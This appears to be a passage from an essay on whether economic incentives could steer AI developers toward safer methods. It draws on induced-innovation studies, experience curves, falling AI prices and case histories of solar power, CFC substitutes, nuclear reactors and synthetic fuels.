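Broad incentives may not help the technology that needs it most. Dechezleprêtre's review reports that general requirements to use renewable energy mainly encouraged patents in wind power, which was already close to competing with fossil fuels, while solar needed more specific subsidies. A general requirement for safer AI might likewise encourage work on add-on techniques that are nearly ready, but do little for new architectures.

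### Response times and specialisation in AI

Inventors' response to the cotton shortage took about three years to peak, and more than half of the long-run effect that Popp found came within five years. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest AI training runs would increase 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five. Even if a safer method attracted researchers as quickly as Indian cotton attracted inventors, by the time it was ready the market could be very different from the one its funders expected.

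AI researchers may respond faster than car makers, because many of their experiments take days and they don't have to retool a factory. Companies can also act before an incentive arrives. Acemoglu and Linn found that drugs with new active ingredients responded most strongly to the current market and to the market five years later. Since research typically starts 10–15 years before approval, they conclude that companies anticipate changes in demand by 10–20 years. But those changes came from ageing, which is unusually easy to predict. To act early on a future rule or subsidy, an AI developer would have to believe that it would survive changes of government and that the method it favoured would still be relevant.

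The studies give good reason to expect AI research to respond to incentives, but its specialisation will make it harder to redirect. The leading AI developers have spent years building staff, software and experience around one family of methods, much as car makers did with engines. The car estimates don't show how large an incentive would overcome this, because nobody has measured the equivalent elasticities for AI. They do suggest that a smaller incentive is needed when more existing expertise carries over, which is another advantage of add-on techniques over new architectures.

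## Experience curves and how much early investment lowers costs

People who want early support for a safer AI method hope that using the method will make it cheaper, as seems to have happened with solar panels. The experience curve is the usual way to estimate this effect. It is easy to misread because a product's cost can follow the curve closely as production grows, even if the extra production does nothing to lower the cost.

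### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production in the Second World War, reported that the cost of building a given aircraft at a given plant fell as a power of the number already built:

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

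The formula also gives the cost of early support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new product costs $100 per unit once its makers have produced a million, and that an established rival costs a steady $50. With a learning rate of 20%, the new product matches the rival's cost after 8.6 million units. A government that pays the difference on every unit until then spends about $107 million. If the exponent b is half as large, the new product needs 74 million units to catch up and the government spends about $642 million, six times as much. The case for early support therefore depends heavily on b, which is hard to measure.

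### Why a good fit proves little

Most successful products sell in quantities that grow by a fairly steady percentage each year. If production grows at rate g, cumulative production soon grows at about the same rate, so x = x₀ × e^(gt) after t years. Putting this into Wright's law gives:

cost = a × x₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

When cumulative production grows by a constant percentage a year, an experience curve implies that cost also falls by a constant percentage a year. A time trend that ignores production fits the data equally well, but the two explanations have very different implications for a government. If experience lowers the cost, doubling cumulative production ahead of schedule brings the next 20% saving forward. If the cost falls because of progress elsewhere in the economy, the extra production does not lower it. Including both in one regression rarely helps, because cumulative production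 and time move together so closely that the estimates become unstable.

Causation also runs the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out a small model by the economist William Nordhaus that shows how much this can distort the curve. Let m be the yearly fall in cost that would happen without any learning, d the yearly growth in demand that would happen at a constant price, and ε the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Someone who fits Wright's law to the data will find:

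apparent exponent = (m + b × d) / (m × ε + d)

A product with no learning at all (b = 0) can still appear to have a learning rate of 21%, almost exactly what Wright found for aircraft. If its cost falls 5% a year for outside reasons, demand would grow 10% a year regardless of cost, and ε is 1, the apparent exponent is one-third, which corresponds to that rate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated a learning exponent of about 1 for AI research. Their estimate has the same weakness, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both risen steeply over the same period. Some of the efficiency gains might have happened without the extra effort, and some of the extra effort may have come because AI was improving.

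### Wartime factories

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, researchers need a product whose makers expanded and then cut production for reasons unrelated to its cost. American weapons in the Second World War come close. The armed forces bought what they needed to fight, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders rose steeply and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

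Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data and estimated how much of the fall in cost went with experience and how much with the passage of time. The learning rates below come from their exponents:

| Data | Size of sample | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 series | 14% | 33% |
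| Unit costs of munitions | 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the army | 7 series | 7% | 54% |

Overall, they conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The learning rates are well below the 20% estimated from the labour data when experience is treated as the only explanation, but extra production did lower costs.

The first two rows are more reliable than the third. The effect in the contract prices disappears when each branch has its own time trend, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess firms' prewar output of each product. Other plausible guesses raise the time trend's share to at most about 70%. The researchers had no monthly figures for research spending, which grew quickly during the war and may explain part of both effects.

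Treating wartime demand as unrelated to cost is easier to defend for the whole war effort than for a single factory. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, points out that officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest. In ordinary learning regressions on aircraft data, he finds clear signs that higher productivity attracted orders. He therefore measured demand for each production line by the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. A decision to buy more bombers and fewer fighters depended on military strategy and had little to do with how efficient any one bomber plant was.

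With this correction, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. The gain over the following year was 60–100% larger in plants that were already working close to capacity. Those plants had the most to gain from new methods, because they couldn't meet the orders just by working their machines and staff a little harder. They switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, and sent more work to subcontractors. They also kept absenteeism down better than plants with spare capacity.

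A producer learns little from a subsidised order that it can fill with idle capacity. Gains from new equipment can also be mistaken for gains from experience. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers. Using better data on capital, the study found that most of the famous gain in labour productivity came from investment in the yards. This mistake is especially easy to make about AI developers because they constantly install new equipment.

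### What made solar panels cheaper

No war has interrupted the growth of solar power, so researchers have tried another approach, which is to take the cost of a panel apart. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, built an equation for the cost of a watt of capacity from physical quantities and input prices. In simplified form it is:

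cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts produced × share of output that works)

They filled in the equation for three years:

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Module cost per watt, in 2015 dollars | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight converted to power | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Thickness of silicon used, including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.86 mm | 0.4 mm |
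| Share of output that works | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical plant's yearly output, in megawatts | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 |

The silicon for a square metre of solar cells fell from about $730 to $24, because manufacturers paid less per kilogram and used much less of it. Converting more of the sunlight into electricity was the largest single improvement and accounted for almost 25% of the total fall in cost.

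Kavlak and colleagues then examined what kind of effort produced each improvement, and found that government and private research contributed most over the whole period. Economies of scale became nearly as important as research after 2001, when plants became far larger. In their formula, larger plants alone cut plant-related costs per wafer by about a third between 1980 and 2001, and by another 63% between 2001 and 2012. Learning by doing, which is what workers and managers learn from running the production line, contributed less.

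Gregory Nemet's earlier study, *Beyond the Learning Curve* (2006), attributed 43% of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, 30% to more efficient modules and 12% to cheaper silicon. It gave scale a larger role in the early years than Kavlak and colleagues do, but it also found that learning by doing had a limited effect. The disagreement about scale suggests that both studies' percentages are rough estimates.

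Subsidies for buyers helped mainly by creating a market that made research and large factories worth paying for, since workers' practice contributed so little. Kavlak and colleagues credit policies of this kind with a large share of the cost decline. Todd Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation* (2023) models competing panel manufacturers who decide how much to invest in better technology. He finds that ignoring those investments leads to wrong estimates of the long-run effect of subsidies, and that one country's subsidies increase solar adoption in others because the manufacturers sell worldwide. This is good for the climate but may be unwelcome to a government that wants to give its own industry a lasting lead.

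Other industries also benefited from some of solar's gains. Electronics firms buy silicon too, and anyone can learn to run a large factory. This did not hurt solar's prospects, because coal plant operators had little use for cheap silicon.

### Forecasts and technologies that stayed expensive

Experience curves have a good record as forecasts. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs from the models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections had costs falling 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling more than 6% a year. Costs actually fell about 15% a year. Forecasts that extended past trends would have done much better.

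If solar production keeps growing as it has, a time trend and an experience curve predict similar prices, so a forecast can be accurate whether or not deployment causes prices to fall. But Way and colleagues also conclude that a fast transition to clean energy would be cheaper than a slow one, which requires deployment to cause part of the fall. The wartime estimates suggest that it does, though perhaps not as much as the raw experience curve implies.

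Many technologies have no such curve. Way and colleagues note that nuclear power did not become cheaper over decades of use, and that fossil fuels cost roughly what they did more than a century ago, adjusted for inflation. In the wartime data, army contract prices rose for common goods such as clothing, which manufacturers had mass-produced long before the war. Lafond and colleagues conclude that stimulating demand is likely to work only where a product already has a favourable record. A new AI architecture has no record, so its funders would be betting on its learning rate as well as its merits.

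### The falling price of AI

AI prices have fallen faster than solar prices ever did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

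The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors remove it. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than lower costs of running the model.

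Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using a broader measure, which combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. For a given capability, the typical price per token (the unit of text by which companies charge) fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale give estimates from 29% to 59%. Part of the gap arises because Zhu averages across all the models on sale, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest. But even when Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fairly high level of capability, the price per token fell by only slightly more than half each year.

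Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job, a saving that price per token doesn't measure. Zhu also examined prices per completed task and could not establish a decline, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's 13-fold estimate. That estimate is probably a better measure of what a buyer can save by always switching to the cheapest adequate model than of AI prices in general.

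Zhu's data also suggest that AI prices fall more through research, as with solar panels, than through practice, as when workers get quicker at building the same aircraft. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheaper or more capable models entered the market. Models already on sale hardly changed price, whereas practice should lower prices gradually. List prices are an imperfect guide, though, because a company may run an old model more cheaply every month and keep the savings.

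### How much of the fall each method can keep

To judge whether falling prices could help a safer method overtake its rival, one has to separate improvements that only one method can use from those available to both. Let S stand for everything that makes all AI cheaper, including chips, data centres and general-purpose software, and suppose each method also learns from its own cumulative use:

cost of a method = S × a × x^(−b)

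The costs of the safer method and its rival are both proportional to S, so S cancels out of their ratio. If shared improvements cut S by a factor of 13, both methods become 13 times cheaper and the ratio doesn't change.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, provide a rough breakdown of the fall. They calculated what it cost to run different models on several tests between April 2024 and November 2025, and concentrated on the models that offered the best value at the time. To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and host. They then divided out an outside estimate of the fall in chip prices and attributed what was left to algorithms. Their figures imply these yearly reductions in cost:

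| Source of the reduction | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Algorithms, including better data | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition and pricing | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All sources combined | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The estimate for algorithms is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold for the science questions. It also depends on including only the best-value models. Across all the open models, the same calculation shows no clear algorithmic gain on those questions.

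Competition between hosting companies belongs in S, and so do cheaper chips if both methods run on the same hardware. The algorithmic part is harder to place because in this study it covers every technical gain other than hardware. Some of these gains can help more than one design. Better training data is an example, since the earlier experiments found that newer data mostly helped old and new model recipes alike. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could also work for several architectures. Other gains belong mainly to one design. Software that divides a mixture-of-experts model efficiently across many chips is of little use to a model without experts. In the sample, mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at higher levels of performance, and ordinary models were cheapest at the lowest. But the mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so the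 difference may not come from the architecture.

Nobody has measured how the algorithmic gain divides between shared and method-specific improvements, and the split greatly affects how long support has to last. Suppose a safer method costs three times as much to run as its rival. If the whole 13-fold fall came from the method's own learning, and the rival made no improvements of its own, the gap would close in about five months. If the method's own improvements were worth only 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), closing the gap would take 2.7 years. If the rival's own improvements were also worth 1.5-fold a year, the gap would never close.

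Shared improvements aren't always neutral, either. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when today's models work through long tasks. A safer method that uses hardware the way today's models do would benefit equally, but one that needs a different balance of memory and calculation might get only the 2.6-fold gain and fall behind for that reason alone.

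Method-specific knowledge can also spread to competitors. Lafond and colleagues cite research showing that memory chip makers learned a good deal from one another's production, even across borders, and that experience with one generation of chips carried over to the next in only two of the seven cases studied. An early lead in a safer AI method could similarly fade as competitors copy its best ideas and each new generation of models makes old experience less useful.

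Shared progress can still make a safer method easier to afford. If the riskier system costs $1 per task and the safer one $3, the premium is $2. After a 13-fold fall in both prices, it is about 15 cents, which a hospital or a bank might readily pay. This holds for buyers whose needs stay the same. At the frontier, however, the cost of running the best available model on these tests has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, because developers and customers spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. A threefold price difference is therefore a larger sum for them each year.

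Much of a subsidy that pays customers to use a safer method would therefore go to chips and electricity. Chipmakers would spend some of that money developing better chips, which the rival could also buy. A funder would do more to help the method gain on its rival by paying for work the rival can't easily reuse, such as finding the method's best training recipe and writing software that runs it efficiently. Sales would help mainly by giving a developer a reason to pay for that work itself, as the growing solar market did for panel manufacturers.

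## Case histories from energy and chemicals

Governments and some customers with unusual needs bought solar panels for decades before the panels could compete on price, which gave manufacturers a growing market to invest in. Sandbrink and colleagues treat such low-emission technology as a model for steering other inventions. Three other cases went differently: the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying refrigerants, the nuclear reactor design that beat its rivals, and an American attempt to make fuel from coal. In each case, it matters how closely the new technology could substitute for the old one, who paid for it and for how long, whether it had early customers of its own, whether its rival was improving, and whether the change outlasted the support.

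### Solar power

Bell Labs, a US corporate laboratory, produced the first practical solar cell in 1954. The most important early customers needed power for satellites. According to Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, the US space programme and Department of Defense accounted for more than half of the world market in the 1960s and 1970s. Solar could compete in orbit at over $200 a kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the US wholesale price of electricity, because electricity is so hard to supply there.

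After the oil crises, the United States spent over a billion dollars on solar research between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Almost all of the 20 most important improvements in the technology date from that decade. Energy prices then fell and governments lost interest, but the industry kept growing until the late 1990s by selling to telephone companies with remote relay stations, to homes far from the grid, and to makers of calculators, watches and toys. None of these customers depended on energy policy. Nemet considers solar lucky to have had these markets, because many technologies have no such niche.

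Japan launched the first large rooftop solar subsidy in 1994. The government announced in advance that the subsidy would decline, and it reached zero after ten years. The cost of an installation fell by more than 65% over the following decade, according to MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy. Nemet thinks predictability mattered more than generosity, because a large factory pays for itself only over years of sales. California had offered generous incentives for wind and solar in the early 1980s, but companies couldn't rely on them to continue.

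Germany followed in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, which guarantees the owner of a solar panel a fixed price for its electricity. According to Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), the tariff quadrupled the world market, and German engineering firms began to build machines specifically for making panels. But demand grew faster than supply, and panel prices rose for several years in the middle of the decade. Nemet roughly estimates that more expensive materials caused half of the increase. The rest probably came from subsidised customers being willing to pay more, so part of the subsidy went into the manufacturers' profit margins.

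Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, built much larger factories in the 2000s and sold many of their panels to Germany. They bought about $30 billion of equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan, largely with money from Western investors. The Chinese government gave manufacturers billion-dollar lines of credit after 2009 and introduced its own feed-in tariff in 2011. China has been the largest market since 2013. Nemet told Inside Climate News in *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* that about 85% of production now takes place in China.

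Solar's success was not obvious even in 2012, when costs had fallen a hundredfold but Nemet still described it as too expensive for widespread use without substantial further improvement. By 2019 it was the cheapest source of electricity in sunny places, and module prices have now fallen about 75% from their 2017 level. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) puts world capacity at 2,974 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The first thousand gigawatts took more than 40 years to install, and the industry added nearly 700 in 2025 alone. China accounted for about 60% of the 2025 additions, according to *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), a fact sheet from the International Energy Agency's solar programme (IEA PVPS).

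Growth in annual solar installations has slowed from 93% to 28% and then to 16%, as grids have trouble absorbing so much power at midday. But panels are still getting cheaper. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that investment in solar fell 11.5% in 2025 while new capacity rose by over 15%, which implies that each new gigawatt cost nearly a quarter less than in 2024.

It is hard to know whether solar would keep its position without support, because some government has supported it for most of its history. The United States is now providing a test by ending, within about 18 months, a tax credit worth 25–30% of the cost. Nemet expects the American industry to find this hard but thinks solar will continue to grow.

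Solar's history also includes a newer technology, thin-film panels, that failed to displace the leading one, crystalline silicon. Thin-film panels need less raw material and are better suited to mass production, but silicon had dominated the market for three decades when Nemet wrote in 2012. Solar power has become cheaper than coal, and the industry has mostly kept its original design.

### Replacing ozone-depleting chemicals

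Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) entered commercial use in 1928 as a safer replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. In terms of differential technology development, they were a risk-reducing substitute. Nobody knew they posed a larger risk until 1974, when two chemists proposed that CFCs break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

Some uses of CFCs, such as aerosol sprays, were easy to give up because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job at little or no extra cost. The United States banned CFCs in them by 1978, and the chemical company DuPont removed CFCs from its own sprays to protect its image. Because these substitutes were available, the early bans led to hardly any new research, as Dugoua (2023) shows in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*.

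Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a different chemical. Manufacturers began looking for one in the late 1970s and gave up around 1981. They expected the alternatives to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and a new American administration hostile to regulation made it unlikely that anyone would have to buy them.

In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use in rich countries by 1998. Substitutes were only partly ready at the time, though their availability is often given as the reason the treaty succeeded. Chemists had known for decades which molecules were the best candidates, and manufacturers already produced two of them, HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one. But Dugoua says toxicity severely limited the use of HCFC-22 outside foams, and HCFC-142b would have required changes to refrigeration equipment. Companies still had to establish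 whether the other candidates were safe, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt machines to use them.

Dugoua tested the "waiting substitutes" story by counting American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 candidate molecules. The comparison group was 28 industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone. Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. Articles increased by more than 500%.

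These figures are probably too high, because many patents mention several of the molecules and so are counted more than once. When Dugoua treated all 14 as a single group, the increase was still large, at about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

Patents climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Patents rose by a similar amount for molecules that don't appear in consumer products, which is evidence against consumer pressure as the cause. Dugoua's method can't separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from that of the stricter amendments that followed in 1990 and 1992. Scientists also established in March 1988 that CFCs had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, which would have led companies to expect tighter rules regardless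 of the treaty's terms. The evidence is therefore stronger for the whole sequence of rules than for the first agreement alone.

Research on CFC substitutes grew so much because the incentive was enormous; chemists don't seem to have been unusually responsive to it. An outside estimate from 1983 suggested that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500–1,000%. Dugoua combines that estimate with the 135% increase in patents to calculate an elasticity of patenting with respect to price of 0.14–0.27, which lies between Popp's short-run and long-run figures for energy.

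The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban imports of products made with them. Companies could therefore expect their competitors to face the same limits. Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. Dugoua knows of no grants or subsidies for developing the substitutes, so the chemical companies and their customers appear to have paid for that work.

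Dugoua argues that the modest first target made the later ones possible. It forced companies to do research that lowered the expected cost of further cuts, which made it easier for governments to agree on a complete ban. But agreement on the first target depended partly on luck. Dugoua summarises the chief American negotiator's account, in which President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the agreement. In Europe, the presidency of the European Community had recently passed from the United Kingdom, the strongest opponent of regulation.

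### Nuclear reactors

Solar panels and CFC substitutes displaced an established product, but in civilian nuclear power several new designs competed before any was established. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or are cooled with gas. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the industry's first years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

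Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which needed a compact power source for submarines and could pay for it. American engineers and suppliers therefore gained experience with light water before electricity companies were ready to order power stations. Each further reactor added to that experience and made the next order easier to justify. Cowan offers this as a real example of the lock-in that Arthur had modelled.

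Government support for nuclear power went well beyond submarines. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10% by the early 1960s. Around 40% of its research budget went to power reactors. The government also limited the damages the industry would have to pay after an accident. That protection is hard to value, but the study estimates that by 2005 it had been worth at least as much as the commission's total spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

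It is less certain that the market chose the wrong design. Cowan describes light water as "considered inferior" to other technologies, but engineers know the most about the faults of the reactors they have built most often. The alternatives might have turned out to have expensive problems too. Britain and France both developed gas-cooled reactors with strong government support, and both later ordered light-water ones. This could be lock-in, because the American lead had become too large to resist, or the gas-cooled reactors may have had a fair trial and lost. Lock-in was not complete, since Canada continued to build heavy-water reactors.

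Cowan's evidence is stronger on why light water reactors got ahead than on what the world lost as a result. The Navy chose a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, but power stations don't need to be so compact. Demand from satellites could likewise have pushed solar towards designs too expensive to use on the ground. A niche market gives a new technology customers, but it also rewards the features those customers want, which may not make the technology safe or cheap elsewhere.

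### Synthetic fuels

In 1980, after the second sharp rise in oil prices in about six years, the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support the production of oil and gas from coal and oil shale. Congress wanted to reduce the country's dependence on imported oil, which was a security risk. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1981), a briefing for Congress, described the programme as the largest effort ever made to produce such fuels. The corporation was to receive $88 billion, a little under $20 billion of it immediately. Congress set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992.

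Hans Landsberg, in *The Death of Synfuels* (1986), calls the first target wholly unrealistic. Meeting it would have required ten plants, each producing 50,000 barrels a day, at a total cost of $35–45 billion. Nobody had built a plant that size, and the technology was untested. Landsberg thinks the government should have set out to learn which processes worked. The production target distorted the effort, and the corporation's managers behaved like investment bankers, judging applicants by their creditworthiness.

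Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and the companies involved withdrew. Congress cut the corporation's funding by nearly half in 1984. President Reagan signed a bill in December 1985 to close it the following April, although the original law said it would not end before September 1992.

Some of the technology worked. A California project, supported by a $120 million price guarantee, turned coal into gas and used it to generate electricity. The Great Plains plant in North Dakota also began producing gas from coal commercially in late 1984, but it was unprofitable. In August 1985 its private owners abandoned it and defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan guaranteed by the Department of Energy, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The department was left with a working plant it didn't want. A price guarantee would have exposed taxpayers to less risk, because the government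 pays only if the plant produces fuel.

Synthetic petrol made from coal was an almost perfect substitute for ordinary petrol, so motorists had no reason to pay extra for it. Producers therefore had no equivalent of the satellite market for solar cells to keep them going when oil became cheap. They also had to risk billions of dollars on their first full-sized plant, whereas a solar company can build a small factory, learn from it and build a larger one. Nemet lists this gradual scaling among the reasons for solar's success.

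Landsberg nevertheless thought that closing the corporation might be unwise, since oil would become expensive again one day. An abrupt end also makes the next programme less credible, because companies will remember that the government broke its promise of support until at least 1992.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Solar power | CFC substitutes | Light-water reactors | Synthetic fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
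| Close substitute for its rival? | Yes in daylight, less so at night | Yes for some uses, after redesign for others | Yes, compared with other reactors | Almost perfect |
| Who paid, and for how long? | Several governments in turn, over decades, and private buyers | Chemical companies and their customers | The US Navy and other federal agencies, over decades | The US government and energy companies, for under six years |
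| Early niche? | Satellites, remote sites, calculators | Limited: one was already in large-scale production | Submarines | None |
| Did the rival improve? | Energy prices fell in the 1980s, but not permanently | No, and the law restricted its use | Yes, with support from other governments | Yes, oil became much cheaper |
| Did the change outlast the support? | Not fully tested | It did not rely on subsidies, but the rules remain | The lead lasted, but so did some support | No |

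The quickest successful change came where governments restricted the harmful product. This agrees with the economic models in which a tax or a rule achieves more than a research subsidy alone. But companies in that case also had the clearest idea of what to look for, so the treaty doesn't fully explain the speed.

Solar and synthetic fuels both faced the fall in energy prices during the 1980s. Solar had other customers and came in small units, while synthetic fuels had neither advantage. Four cases can't establish that these advantages decide the outcome, because other technologies may have had both and failed anyway. Testing this would require a list of government-backed technologies, chosen without knowing how they turned out, and following all of them.

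The four cases are far from such a list. People study solar power because it became cheap, and the Montreal Protocol because it is one of the few great successes of environmental diplomacy. Synthetic fuels are well documented because Congress had promised so much money. A promising reactor or refrigerant that lost its funding after two years would have left much less to study. So the cases can show that a change is possible and how it came about, but not how often early support works. Nemet accepts that many technologies don't fit the solar model, but he thinks some might, including small nuclear reactors and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

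### Time, decision-makers and substitution in AI

Solar took six decades to become cheap. The chemical industry knew roughly which molecules it needed, but it still took two years to produce a clear rise in patents and about ten to replace most CFCs. Japanese solar panel makers could at least assume that a coal-fired power station would work in much the same way ten years later. AI training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a funder planning a ten-year programme like Japan's would have very little idea what the safer method would eventually have to compete with.

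Solar also benefited from having many governments and customers that decided separately. When the United States lost interest in the 1980s, Japanese electronics companies kept selling small panels, and German and Chinese support came later. Far fewer organisations decide how to train the largest AI models. That could make an agreement easier to reach, but if the leading companies reject a safer method, few others could adopt it. A single large customer might also have as much influence as the Navy had over reactors. An agreement would be harder to enforce than the Montreal Protocol, because a customs officer can have a refrigerator tested for CFCs, while a user usually can't tell from a model's answers how its developer trained it.

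Substitution is the hardest of these differences to judge. Feng and Lazkano (2025), in *Energy Storage and Clean Energy Transitions*, collect estimates of how easily clean energy replaces dirty energy. One older study puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.9, and later ones put it at 1.6–1.8 for the energy and electricity sectors. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a temporary subsidy doesn't end the harm if the elasticity is below 1.5, and the later estimates are only slightly above that. Substitution is difficult because solar panels produce nothing at night. Feng and Lazkano find that subsidising energy storage can greatly shorten the period for which clean research needs support if the elasticity is 1.5, but is unnecessary if it is 3 or 10.

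Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI methods. For routine work the elasticity may be high, since a business can often switch models by changing a few lines of software and has no power station to scrap. A safer method that matched its rival could therefore spread much faster than solar did. But customers could leave just as easily, and a method that was slightly worse or more expensive might face the same problem as petrol made from coal. It would then need customers with requirements the leading models can't meet. An aircraft maker, for example, may have to show a regulator exactly why its software made a decision.

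## Case histories from computing and the claim that compute decides

Chips keep improving regardless of which AI methods people support. Some people who work in AI conclude that cheaper computing determines what developers will build, so trying to steer them is futile. The history of computing has good evidence for this view, but also some exceptions.

### The argument that nobody can steer

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. They claim that whatever people choose, the same inventions will arrive in much the same sequence and form. They say bans and subsidies can delay a technology but can't prevent it.

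They begin with examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Isolated societies also converge. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately for over 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigation, street grids, the number zero and tax-collecting bureaucracies.

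Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. It is weaker evidence about whether a society can choose between projects, because Hall and Héroult were already looking for the same thing. The patent record also omits inventions that were feasible for a century but that nobody attempted.

The essay's evidence from AI is more relevant. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the world did not have enough chips to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until about 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022, so developers evidently put new computing capacity to use quickly. But the calculation starts from the compute GPT-4 used, so it takes the model's design as given. If nobody had invented the Transformer, the same chips would have produced a much weaker model, and developers might have spent the money on something else.

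### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a reason why compute might also determine which method wins. He argues that AI researchers usually work as if their computing budget will stay the same. If it did, the best way to improve a system would be to build in what people already know about the problem. This helps at first, but within a few years compute becomes far cheaper, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of general methods that can use the extra compute. The two general methods he has in mind are search (trying out many possibilities) and learning from data.

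His examples cover several decades. Chess researchers tried to capture how experts think, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that compute explained 49–94% of the variation in performance, with chess at 88%. Between 1957 and 2019, the compute used by chess programs grew about 100 million-fold, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results.

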